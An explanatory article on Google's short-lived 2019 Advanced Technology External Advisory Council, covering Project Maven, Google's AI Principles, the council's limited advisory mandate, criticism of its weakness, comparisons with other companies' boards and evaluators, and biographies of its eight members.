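# Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council: the March 2019 announcement, its mandate and its eight members

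## How Google came to announce the council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of eight people from outside the company who would advise it on ethical questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Google ended the council nine days later, on 4 April, before the members had met. Five of the eight were academics; the others were a retired diplomat, the head of a drone company and the president of a conservative think tank. They were to discuss questions arising under Google's AI Principles, rules for its own AI work that the company had published in June 2018. Google had drafted those rules during a staff revolt over a military contract.

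### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage with AI. It asked companies for machine-learning software to pick out buildings and other objects in the images that its 1,100 drones collected. According to The Intercept (2018), the purpose was to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google won an 18-month contract in September 2017 and tried to hide its part behind a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. That month Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, wrote to colleagues about "the need to keep Google under the radar", in an email that The Intercept (2019) quoted.

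Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March 2018. Google's managers told staff that it was worth only $9 million, and the company insisted that the work was "non-offensive". Leaks then showed that senior executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that included the line "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to end the contract and commit not to develop any military technologies.

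Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting in April 2018 that the company was drafting ethical principles. According to sources who spoke to the news site Defense One, cited in Fortune (2018), she also promised that Google would take on no more work like Maven until the principles were in place. On 1 June she told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. The company did not commit to staying out of other military AI contracts.

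### The AI Principles

Google published the rules later that month in a post titled *AI at Google: our principles*. The first of their two parts listed seven objectives. Under the first six, Google's AI was to benefit society, treat people without unfair bias, go through safety testing, stay under human control, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. The seventh was that Google would make its AI available for uses that fit the principles. To judge a use, the company would consider the technology's main purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one, whether the technology was unique or widely available, the scale of its impact, and whether Google was selling a general-purpose tool, fitting tools together for a customer or building something to order.

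The second part was a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

1. Technologies likely to do overall harm.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in breach of internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

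The first of these four is a balancing test rather than a flat ban, since Google reserved the right to go ahead where it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The third depends on norms that Google did not name. It is arguable whether the second would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in video does not itself injure anyone, but labelling them to help bombers hit the right targets comes close to facilitating injury. Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

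In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad tenets (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and removed the section that ruled out weapons and surveillance uses (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the revision, Google cited the spread of AI into everyday life, the common standards that governments and other bodies had since published, and a global competition for AI leadership in which it believed democracies should lead.

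Google announced the council in March 2019, when a staff petition could still make Google give up a contract. That had changed by spring 2026, when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal and that management went ahead anyway.

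### The internal review, and a promise of outsiders

Google had kept the principles "intentionally high-level", so somebody had to decide what they meant for a particular product or deal. In December 2018, six months after the principles came out, Google published a progress report describing the three groups that did this. A responsible innovation team ran the process from day to day and made the first assessment of each case. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet supplied technical and product knowledge. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, as well as decisions that affected several products.

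Walker, who would announce the outside council, oversaw the writing of the principles and then became chair of the Advanced Technology Review Council, according to Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Kent Walker*. That was probably the executives' council, although Google did not name that group in its December post. If so, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council took its name from the internal body it was to complement.

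By December the reviewers had completed more than 100 reviews, estimating the scale, severity and likelihood of each project's best and worst outcomes. Google wrote that most projects fitted the principles, but that it had modified some, including research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading software). It had held off on a few others, such as a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would let any customer's software identify faces. Google wanted to work through "important technology and policy questions" before offering one. It did not say how many projects it had changed or stopped.

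Everyone in the three groups worked for Google or Alphabet. Near the end of the same post, Google wrote that it would expand the process to include "an external advisory group" of experts from a variety of disciplines. It did not name any members or give a date.

### 26 March 2019

The announcement came a little over three months later at EmTech Digital, the annual conference on AI that the magazine MIT Technology Review runs in San Francisco. Kent Walker spoke on the second day, Tuesday 26 March. He was then Google's senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer, the title he has in Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* (2019). (Google's blog now shows a later title, president of global affairs, above the post he wrote that day, which can mislead anyone who reads the page as a record of 2019.)

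Walker spoke about how Google decides which uses of AI are acceptable. He said the company had thought it important "to establish rigorous internal reviews", and admitted to "a built-in tension" in the idea of responsible innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI’s big challenge* (2019). He gave two examples from the December post, saying that Google had gone ahead with lip-reading technology but had not released facial recognition tools. Both technologies work on images of faces and could be abused, so they are a fair example of reviewers treating similar technologies differently. The contrast is a little sharper in SiliconANGLE's report than in Google's own account, though. SiliconANGLE wrote of a decision to "roll out" lip reading, whereas Google had described research in December, which it had changed to spell out the benefits for people who need assistance and the limits of the model.

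Walker announced the council, saying that the "next chapter" after the internal reviews was to build on Google's work with people outside the company.

At the conference, Rashida Richardson, director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, doubted that the principles were clear enough to advise on. She pointed to how heavily Google relied on the word "appropriate" and asked, "Who is defining what appropriate means?", Packt Hub reported the next day. The word or its adverb occurs six times in the principles, and some of the commitments depend entirely on it. For example, Google promised "appropriate human direction and control" of its AI without saying how much that was. Walker said that Google wanted the council to make such discussion more definite, and that more than 300 people at the company were looking at fairness in machine learning.

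Google published the written announcement on its blog the same Tuesday, but it is unclear whether the post or the talk came first. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, began with the principles and presented the council as a complement to the "internal governance structure", much as Google had in December. He then introduced the eight members in a few lines each and said that they would hold four meetings during 2019, starting in April. The post linked to a four-page PDF with fuller biographies, Google (2019). The header on its pages shows that it was printed from a Google Docs file on 26 March, but the text may have been written earlier.

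### What else was in the news

Two of Google's competitors had made announcements about AI ethics the day before. Harry Shum, head of Microsoft's AI and research group, told the same conference on Monday that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility checks that its products go through before release, according to Cosmic Log's *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist* (2019). Pressed by a questioner about military customers, Shum said that Microsoft would "absolutely" offer them its technology. Amazon announced a programme of research grants on fairness in AI with the US government's National Science Foundation, to which Amazon and the foundation would each commit up to $10 million over three years.

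On 25 March The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had found 5,000 pages about Google's work on Project Maven and had refused to release any of them. One of its journalists had asked for the documents more than a year earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The Pentagon based its refusal on a decision of 18 December 2018. *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (Hershman, 2018) exempted Maven's infrastructure, technical and program information from disclosure. The public therefore had no way to check Google's statement that its work had been non-offensive.

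Walker had told staff by email a few weeks earlier that the Maven contract was about to end and that another company, which he did not name, would take over the work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email and reported on it on 1 March, saw this as Google hedging on its promise to leave the programme. Walker told staff that the internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. The decision fits the seventh objective, which distinguishes general-purpose tools from custom work. That distinction allowed Google to stop writing software for Maven and still rent computers to the company that took over.

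Meanwhile the Pentagon was complaining that Google did too little for it. On 14 March General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that American companies' work in China brought "a direct benefit to the Chinese military". At the same hearing Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, accused Google of "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". President Trump then criticised Google on Twitter along the same lines. Google denied working with the Chinese military and said it was helping the American military with cybersecurity, recruiting and health care, all of which the principles allowed. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military innovation, saw a real risk that Google's work in China could help the Chinese military, but no definitive evidence in open sources that it had done so directly, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns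 Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*.

On 27 March, the day after Walker's announcement, Pichai met Dunford at the Pentagon. Fox Business' *Trump says Google is committed to US not Chinese military* reported that Google had asked for the meeting. Pichai also met Trump, who tweeted afterwards that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military".

Google said the council would complement its internal reviews and bring "diverse perspectives to inform our work". VentureBeat (2019) guessed on the day that Google was trying to fend off criticism of companies' AI projects, and suspected that the timing, a day after Amazon's and Microsoft's announcements, was no coincidence. Packt Hub printed the same guess in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. The conference schedule explains at least part of the timing, since Shum and Walker were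 speakers at the same two-day event.

On 1 April 2019, MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* offered a different guess, that Google may have set up the council, and put the drone company's chief and the think tank's president on it, to appease critics on the right. It cited Pichai's meeting with Trump at about the time of the announcement. But Google had promised an external group in December 2018, three months before Dunford's testimony, so the plan for a council did not begin with the quarrel over China. The quarrel could still have influenced whom Google invited and when it named them. Walker did not explain either choice in his post.

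## What the council was asked to do and what power it had

Google described the council's job in a few sentences of Walker's blog post and a shorter paragraph at the top of the PDF. These texts describe a group that would discuss hard questions with Google and leave the decisions to the company. Neither text is a charter or refers to one.

### The wording of the mandate

Walker wrote that the group would "consider some of Google's most complex challenges that arise under our AI Principles". "Consider" does not imply that the members would decide anything. "Some of" implies that somebody would choose which challenges reached them, but Walker did not say who. Google's internal review already sent its hardest cases to a council of senior executives, so both councils could have received the same case. It is unclear whether the external council would have seen such a case before or after the executives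 ruled, or at all.

Walker gave two examples, facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Both apply to many products, which suggests the council would discuss general policy more than review single launches. He did not mention military work, although a military contract had led Google to write the principles. But his list was open-ended, and Kelsey Piper, in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, included military applications and AI's usefulness to authoritarian states among the concerns the council would have taken up.

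The members were to provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Walker did not ask them for a joint recommendation or a vote. Google used almost the same words in the PDF and added that it would engage the experts "in robust discussion of these important issues". The council was to be one of several sources of opinion, since Walker wrote of "consulting with the experts on ATEAC" and gathering feedback from partners and organisations around the world.

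The members were to serve only during 2019 and hold four meetings. Walker called them the "inaugural" council, which suggests that Google expected to appoint others later, but he gave no rules for appointing, renewing or removing members.

Google also planned to publish "a report summarizing the discussions". Walker gave no date for it and did not say whether the members would approve the text. Such a summary could leave out who objected to what and whether Google changed anything as a result. Google would also encourage the members to share "generalizable learnings" in their other work. This suggests they could discuss broad lessons publicly but perhaps not particular products or drafts, though Walker set out no confidentiality rule.

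The members would represent their own views and "not speak for their institutions". A university or think tank would therefore not have to answer for what its professor or president told Google, but members who disagreed with the company would do so without their institution's backing.

Walker did not promise the members access to Google's documents, staff or unreleased products. He gave them no power to block or delay a project, and he did not commit Google to answering their advice, even privately. Google may have settled some of these points in its correspondence with the members, but the public could not have held Google to unpublished terms.

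### How the press described it

Two news outlets described a much stronger body. The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* said Google had created the council "to oversee and implement its AI principles", but in the PDF Google had assigned implementation to its "internal governance structures". ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that the panel "would have intervened" if a controversy like Project Maven came up again. Google had not announced any way for the council to find out what the company was doing, which it would have needed for oversight, or any power to act, which it would have needed to intervene.

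Android Authority's *That week-old Google AI ethics council?* (2019) came closer, describing a council that would monitor the ethical effects of new technologies and inform Google and other companies of any concerns. "Inform" matches Walker's wording, but "monitor" is still too strong for a group with four meetings and no announced access to anything between meetings.

### The planned first meeting

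Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath and one of the eight members, described the plan for the first meeting in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post she wrote after Google ended the council. She wrote that the members were to spend an entire day on a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. Google wanted them to "stress test" the draft by looking for weaknesses. The day would have taken up "at least 1/4" of the time Google expected from the members, which fits the four meetings in Walker's post and implies that each would have lasted about a day.

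Bryson did not describe the draft's contents and apparently had not seen it. The draft may have grown out of Google's 2018 decision to hold off on selling a general-purpose facial recognition API, but Bryson did not make that connection.

A stress test could expose gaps in a policy. Bryson, for example, wanted to ask whether Google's policy covered only faces or also the other ways software can learn about people, such as from their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, the way they use a pen on a tablet, and what they write. If it covered only faces, a team at Google could comply with it and still build a tool that identified people or read their moods by other means. A member could point this out without any formal power, and the drafters might well have welcomed it, since the people Bryson spoke to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. But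 if Google had kept the narrow policy anyway, the mandate gave the members no further step to take.

Bryson was explicit about who would have had the last word: "There was never meant to be executive control of Google by the council."

### The case for advice without control

Bryson thought the council was worth having on those terms. Governments decide what is legal, but technology companies often learn first what their products can do, and Bryson argued that they have a responsibility to act on that knowledge before governments do. If so, a company's internal policy helps protect the public, and outsiders can strengthen that protection by improving the policy. Google needed members who thought differently from its own staff to do this, "people Google would never have in house". Bryson also objected to calling the council an ethics board, because its value lay in its members knowing as many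 different things as possible.

Bryson concluded that everyone would be less safe the following month than if the council had met. This is a strong claim to base on one day's discussion of a draft. It is true only if the members would have found something important, Google would have changed the policy because of it, and the change would have taken effect within weeks.

Bryson had been more modest on the day of the announcement, tweeting "I doubt I can secure anything against a $1T company". The Register thought this was realistic. It pointed out that Alphabet had recently disbanded the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, its health AI business, shortly after the panel urged DeepMind to clarify its relationship with Google.

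### The case that the council was too weak

Piper argued that Google had designed the council badly, apart from the outcry over its members. She called a seat on it "an unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could learn in four meetings what Google was doing with AI, let alone offer nuanced guidance on it. The day before, Vox had questioned whether Google would use the panel for internal guidance at all, writing, "What it definitely will be used for is PR" (quoted in pbokelly, 2019, *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*). Bryson's account partly answers Vox's doubt, because Google did intend to present a real internal policy to the members. It does not answer Piper's criticism that the council was toothless, since Bryson agreed that it had no control but did not think it needed any.

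Other critics wanted a body with authority. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected advice from experts after the council ended. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted a group that worked from international human rights law and had "authority to say no to projects". Rashida Richardson, who had questioned Google's principles at EmTech Digital, wanted "real oversight authority" and asked companies to specify what their boards do, so that the public can tell whether a board is "just another rubber stamp". Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, wanted "clear and robust institutional powers" but thought the trouble began with Google's principles. People in universities, civil society and technology companies had told him the principles were flexible enough that Google would not have to compromise its long-term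 growth. A council advising on such principles would have had little basis for telling Google it had broken one.

Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year would alter the direction of research or products, because software teams work in short cycles and change their plans constantly. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University wrote that ethics boards are "nobody's day job" and that their infrequent conversations offer insight at best and cover at worst.

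If each of the four meetings had lasted eight hours, the council would have met for 32 hours in 2019. Google's internal reviewers had completed more than 100 reviews in their first six months, or more than 200 a year at the same pace. If the council had considered 200 reviews, it would have had less than ten minutes for each, or about seven with one day set aside for facial recognition.

Google never meant the council to review every product. At a day per subject, the members could have examined four policies in the year, a reasonable load for part-time advisers. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against Piper's standard, that the council should understand everything Google was doing, than against Google's plan. Raicu's objection still holds, because a team could have started and launched a product between two meetings, and the members would have heard about it only if someone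 at Google had chosen to tell them.

Bryson and the critics disagreed mainly about how Google would have treated unwelcome advice. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher at Data & Society, thought companies were comfortable with the daily work of finding and reducing harms but "terrified" of judgments about whether they should drop a product line altogether. Stress-testing a draft policy is mostly the first kind of work, so Google might well have used the council's feedback. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any advisory panel's recommendation stopping a company from doing what the market demanded. The council never met, so there is no example of how Google would have responded to its advice.

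Piper argued that a better board would publish specific recommendations, and Google would then tell the public whether it had followed them and why. Google would still have made every decision, but outsiders could have seen when it rejected advice and judged its reasons. A summary of discussions would not have guaranteed that.

### The design choices Google left open

Four years later, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out five questions for a company to settle: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. Google had named eight members and sketched their responsibilities, but it had published very little on the other three questions.

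The council's job was close to one responsibility on their list, interpreting a company's ethics principles. They expect this to reduce risk more when the principles are public and the board's interpretation binds the company. Google's principles were public, but nothing in the mandate made the council's interpretation binding.

The council's access to information was also limited, because outside boards depend on public sources and whatever the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold material, delay it or bury it in long documents, intentionally or not. On facial recognition, Google would have supplied the draft policy and probably much of the evidence for judging it. Google did not announce a budget for members to hire their own experts, or say whether they could call an emergency meeting.

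Other companies settled these questions differently. Meta's Oversight Board rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Axon, which makes Tasers, had a board on AI and policing that effectively ended in 2022. The table compares both boards with Google's plan. It uses figures that Schuett and colleagues collected, Walker's post, and Piper's report that serving on Google's council was unpaid.

| | Google's council | Axon's policing board | Meta's Oversight Board |
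|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| Meetings | Four planned for 2019 | Two official meetings a year, with contact in between | One a year, plus special meetings; members work part-time |
| Pay | None | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting and travel | Reportedly a six-figure salary |
| Reporting | One summary planned, by Google | Two annual reports | Minutes not public; reporters sometimes admitted |
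| Binding decisions | No | No | Yes, on content moderation |

Google's council would have met four times a year, more often than Axon's board, so its meetings were not unusually few for a group of advisers. Axon's case also shows that regular meetings help little when a company doesn't have to consult its board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without asking them first. Google also had not promised to consult its council before any particular decision.

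Schuett and colleagues think that boards with binding powers are probably more effective, but they expect many companies to refuse to create them. If they are right, Google might have responded to Gregory's demand for a veto by having no council. They also point out that a contract cannot force a company to obey a board, since the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract. Advisers can also apply pressure in other ways, for example by publishing their conclusions or resigning in protest. Google's members were free to resign from the start, but it is unclear whether they could have published their conclusions about a draft policy.

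### Outside evaluators in 2026

When Google ended the council, it promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions on these topics", without mentioning meetings or a report. By late 2026 two of its competitors had admitted outsiders on more detailed terms, though to evaluate models and safety practices rather than to serve as advisers. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic can redact confidential material but cannot veto what the team publishes, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely shared their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had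 found most informative. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Their access looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can also tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions, whereas Google gave council members no stated right to comment on its summary of their discussions.

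## The eight members and their backgrounds

Five of the eight members had worked with machine learning in some form, as researchers or engineers. The other three were a philosopher, a diplomat and a former head of the US government's personnel office. Walker's short introductions and the longer biographies in the PDF omit different details.

Google had begun recruiting at least three months earlier. Bryson dates her unpaid appointment to December 2018 in her June 2025 curriculum vitae, the same month Google first promised an external group. At least one appointment therefore came before General Dunford's complaint about China in March 2019. James (2019) wrote in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* that Google "decided this year" to create the council, so James's invitation may have come later. The members did not pick one another. Bryson learned the other names from an email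 and put off looking them up because she was busy.

### The five academics

Alessandro Acquisti, who withdrew before Google ended the council, was a professor of information technology and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained as an economist in Dublin and London, earned a doctorate in information systems at Berkeley, and studies how people value their privacy and what they trade it for. Of the eight, he had worked most directly on facial recognition. In 2011 he and his colleagues Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman presented experiments that used only off-the-shelf software and photos anyone could find online. They later published the work as *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*.

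In *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, Acquisti (2012) described the results to a US Senate subcommittee. The team compared photos from a dating site whose members used pseudonyms with Facebook profile pictures that search engines could reach, and identified about 10% of the members. They then photographed students on a college campus with a webcam and identified about a third of them. For some of those students, they also predicted personal interests and the first five digits of their Social Security numbers, starting with only a photo of the face. The method did not yet work nationwide, because comparing one face with photos of 280 million Americans would have taken more than four hours on the team's hardware, and the software would have confused people who looked alike. Acquisti expected both limits to ease within a few years.

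For anyone reviewing Google's draft policy on facial recognition, these experiments suggest that Google could refuse to sell a service that identifies faces and still help other people's software identify them, by making named photos easy to find. Acquisti had also told the senators that industry self-regulation alone was unlikely to strike a balance between uses and abuses, and an internal Google policy is a form of self-regulation. He had been a visiting scientist at Google, according to MIT Sloan's *Alessandro Acquisti*. He moved to MIT in July 2025, according to *Research Group Probes the Challenges of Digital Privacy* (Krass, 2025).

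Joanna Bryson was a reader in computer science at the University of Bath, a rank Google translated as associate professor. She took four degrees, alternating between behaviour (Chicago, then Edinburgh) and computing (Edinburgh, then MIT), and according to the PDF she works on AI to understand human behaviour. In 2010 she helped write the UK research councils' Principles of Robotics, under which robots are products for which people remain responsible. Walker's post mentioned only her consulting for companies, notably on the toy that became LEGO Mindstorms. In the PDF, Google added that she had advised the Red Cross on autonomous weapons, Chatham House on AI and nuclear risk, and several parliaments and regulators on AI rules.

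Her best-known work on fairness is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), which she wrote with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan. They studied software that turns each word into a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a huge sample of web text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Judged by how similar their lists were, flowers were closer to pleasant words and insects to unpleasant ones, as most people would expect. Names common among white Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were, and women's names were closer to words about family than to words about careers.

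The software picked up these associations from ordinary writing as it learned the language, without anyone programming them, so a company cannot make a product fair just by hiring programmers without prejudices. Bryson could have raised that point in a discussion of fairness, besides the questions about voice and posture that she meant to ask about facial recognition. She has been professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin since February 2020.

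De Kai was a computer science professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and held a research post at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. He has a first degree in computer engineering from San Diego, a doctorate from Berkeley and an executive MBA. He researches machine translation, as well as music and cognition. According to Google, his doctoral thesis was among the first to argue that language software should learn from data, and the centre he founded at HKUST launched the world's first web translator more than twenty years before the council. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in the field, named him one of its 17 founding fellows.

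Machine translation often raises questions of fairness. Some languages have a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system translating from one of them into English has to choose. If most doctors in its training text are men and most nurses are women, it will tend to call a doctor "he" and a nurse "she". De Kai had spent his career studying how such systems learn, and could have explained what engineers can change about this and what the trade-offs are. He has since written *Raising AI* (2025), a book for general readers.

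Bubacarr Bah held the German Research Chair of Mathematics, with a specialisation in data science, at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) in South Africa. He also taught at Stellenbosch University. Walker called that post an assistant professorship, but DS-I Africa, a consortium for health data science, lists it as an adjunct senior lectureship. The adjunct title suggests that AIMS was his main employer. Bah had been a schoolteacher in The Gambia before he took a degree in mathematics and physics there. He then earned a master's at Oxford and a doctorate in applied and computational mathematics at Edinburgh, and held research posts in Switzerland and Texas.

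Bubacarr Bah was the only member who worked in Africa. On fairness, he could have asked whose data a system had learned from, since a face recogniser built on photos from one part of the world may make more mistakes in another. He now heads data science at the Medical Research Council's unit in The Gambia, where his subjects include infectious disease modelling, according to his website, *Bubacarr Bah, PhD*. His staff page at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, *Dr Bubacarr Bah*, lists a 2026 paper he co-wrote on telling groups of Hainan gibbons apart by their calls. The paper came long after the council, but it shows the sort of problem he works on, and the same general approach can identify people by their voices.

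Luciano Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, where he directed the Digital Ethics Lab. He also chaired the data ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), one of five of his books that Google listed, connects privacy with "informational friction", his term for whatever makes it hard for information about a person to reach other people. A stranger in a crowd has some privacy because finding out their name takes effort. Acquisti's webcam experiment removed most of that effort. Floridi could therefore have given the council a way to explain what people lose when software can identify them, even if nobody misuses the name.

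Floridi had advised Google before, on a council it set up in 2014 to consider Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop some results about them. Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) reported on 28 March that he was excited to join the new council. In 2023 he moved to Yale University to direct its Digital Ethics Center.

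### The company head and the two think-tank presidents

Dyan Gibbens was the founder and chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company in Texas. She studied engineering and learned to fly at the US Air Force Academy, then worked for the Air Force as an acquisitions officer while earning an MBA. The PDF omits what she was acquiring, but Team Digitale's *Dyan Gibbens*, an apparently earlier biography on an Italian government site, has almost the same sentence and adds that she was "managing stealth nuclear cruise missiles". She later managed engineering and logistics for Air Force One and for Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. She had nearly finished a doctorate when Trumbull began to succeed, according to InnovationMap's *Houston drone company has big business on the horizon*.

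Trumbull mainly inspected energy facilities. Its drones carry cameras and laser scanners around sites that are dangerous or expensive for people to reach, and its first two clients were ExxonMobil and Chevron. Trumbull's *Inspection Data for Energy* lists chimneys, cooling towers, ships' hulls and wind turbines among the things the company inspects, and describes work on software that would spot faults in the images. Walker's post described the company as working in "energy and defense". Trumbull's *Government* names the Air Force, special operations forces, the FBI and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA among the bodies the company has supported. But the page also mentions the innovation arm of the US Space Force, which did not exist in March 2019, so it doesn't reliably show who the customers were when Google chose Gibbens.

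Her doctoral research included computer vision, so she knew the technology as well as the business. She could have told the council how well software interprets images taken from a moving aircraft in bad light. This matters for facial recognition because a policy based on clear, front-facing photos may not suit drone cameras. Project Maven's task was also to find objects in drone footage, and some objections to her appointment concerned her company's military connections.

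Gibbens began advising the Air Force's innovation arm in 2020 and later advised the Space Force's, according to AIAA's *Dyan Gibbens*, a 2023 speaker biography. According to the same biography, the White House's chief technology officer asked her in 2020 to serve on the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. Bryson was a founding member of the same group, nominated by Germany. Trumbull lists speaking events up to October 2025.

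Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She had earlier served under President George H. W. Bush, run health and human resources for Governor George Allen of Virginia from 1994 to 1996, and headed the federal Office of Personnel Management under President George W. Bush. In that last job she led 3,600 employees and advised the president on a civil service of 1.8 million people, according to James Madison University. She has also been dean of the school of government at Regent University, and she founded the Gloucester Institute, which trains African-American college students for leadership.

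Google described Heritage differently in its two texts. In his post, Walker wrote that it focused on "free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom and national defense". The PDF lists the same four aims, adds "traditional American values", and calls Heritage and its policies conservative. The post did not mention that Heritage was conservative, although it linked to the PDF. The aim it left out was also the one closest to the social questions over which Google employees objected to James. Walker may have just been saving space, since he shortened every biography, but he added a description of the Carnegie Endowment as the country's oldest international affairs think tank, which is not in the PDF.

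James had no background in AI, and wrote of wanting to contribute "my perspective as a conservative leader". Heritage relied on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience, and James was concerned by reports that Google suppressed conservative voices and skewed its search results. The invitation seemed a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. In most machine-learning research, fairness is a different question, usually whether a system makes more mistakes about people of a particular race or sex, or gives them worse results. A council that included both James and Bryson would have had to choose between these two ideas of fairness or discuss both. James's years at the personnel office were also relevant to how an employer could use software to screen job applicants without discriminating.

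James led Heritage from 2018 to 2021. Conservatives and allies of President Trump criticised Heritage under James, and her successor, Kevin Roberts, spoke of "institutionalizing Trumpism", according to a Wikipedia account that Bryson quoted in a 2024 postscript to her blog post. James later served as Secretary of the Commonwealth under Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin. She is now president of the Gloucester Institute and sits on James Madison University's governing board, with a term that runs to 2027.

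William J. Burns was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had retired in 2014 after 33 years as an American diplomat, serving as ambassador to Jordan and to Russia and ending as deputy secretary of state, the department's second-highest post. He studied history at La Salle University and earned two further degrees in international relations at Oxford. He speaks Russian, Arabic and French, according to the Carnegie Endowment. His memoir, *The Back Channel*, which argues for rebuilding American diplomacy, came out the same month as Google's announcement.

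Nothing in Burns's biography concerns computing, but Google's prohibitions on surveillance and on breaches of international law both depend on his field, diplomacy. He had negotiated with governments that disagree about what international norms require, and could have told Google how one of them might use a facial recognition system after buying it. He served as President Biden's director of the Central Intelligence Agency from 2021 to January 2025. In April 2025, the investment bank Evercore announced that he would join it in June as senior adviser for global affairs.

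### Who was represented

The council had five academics, two think-tank presidents and one company head. Three of the eight members were women (Gibbens, Bryson and James). Four members had their main employer in the United States, two in Britain, one in Hong Kong and one in South Africa.

Counting members by employer slightly overstates how international the council was. Bryson's curriculum vitae records that she lived in Princeton, New Jersey, from August 2015 to January 2020 and worked for Bath at 40% of full time. Five members therefore lived in the United States, and De Kai had a second post there. The three members who did not come from universities were all American. None of the eight worked in continental Europe, Latin America, India or mainland China, though Acquisti and Floridi are Italian by birth.

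The members' knowledge overlapped most on privacy, machine learning and war. Walker had not listed military work among the council's subjects, but Gibbens had served in the Air Force, Burns had dealt with Russia and the Middle East for the State Department, and Bryson had advised on autonomous and nuclear weapons. The council could have held an informed discussion of another contract like Maven if Google had asked it to.

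The council lacked other kinds of experience. None of the biographies mentions a law degree or legal practice, although several members had advised lawmakers. No member came from a civil liberties, human rights or consumer organisation, or from a trade union. None was a police officer, judge or border official who had used facial recognition at work, or an engineer who specialised in building it. Acquisti came closest, but the specialist in his experiments was his colleague Gross. None of the biographies mentions research on whether facial recognition makes more mistakes with some racial groups than others, a question that combines both subjects Walker had named.

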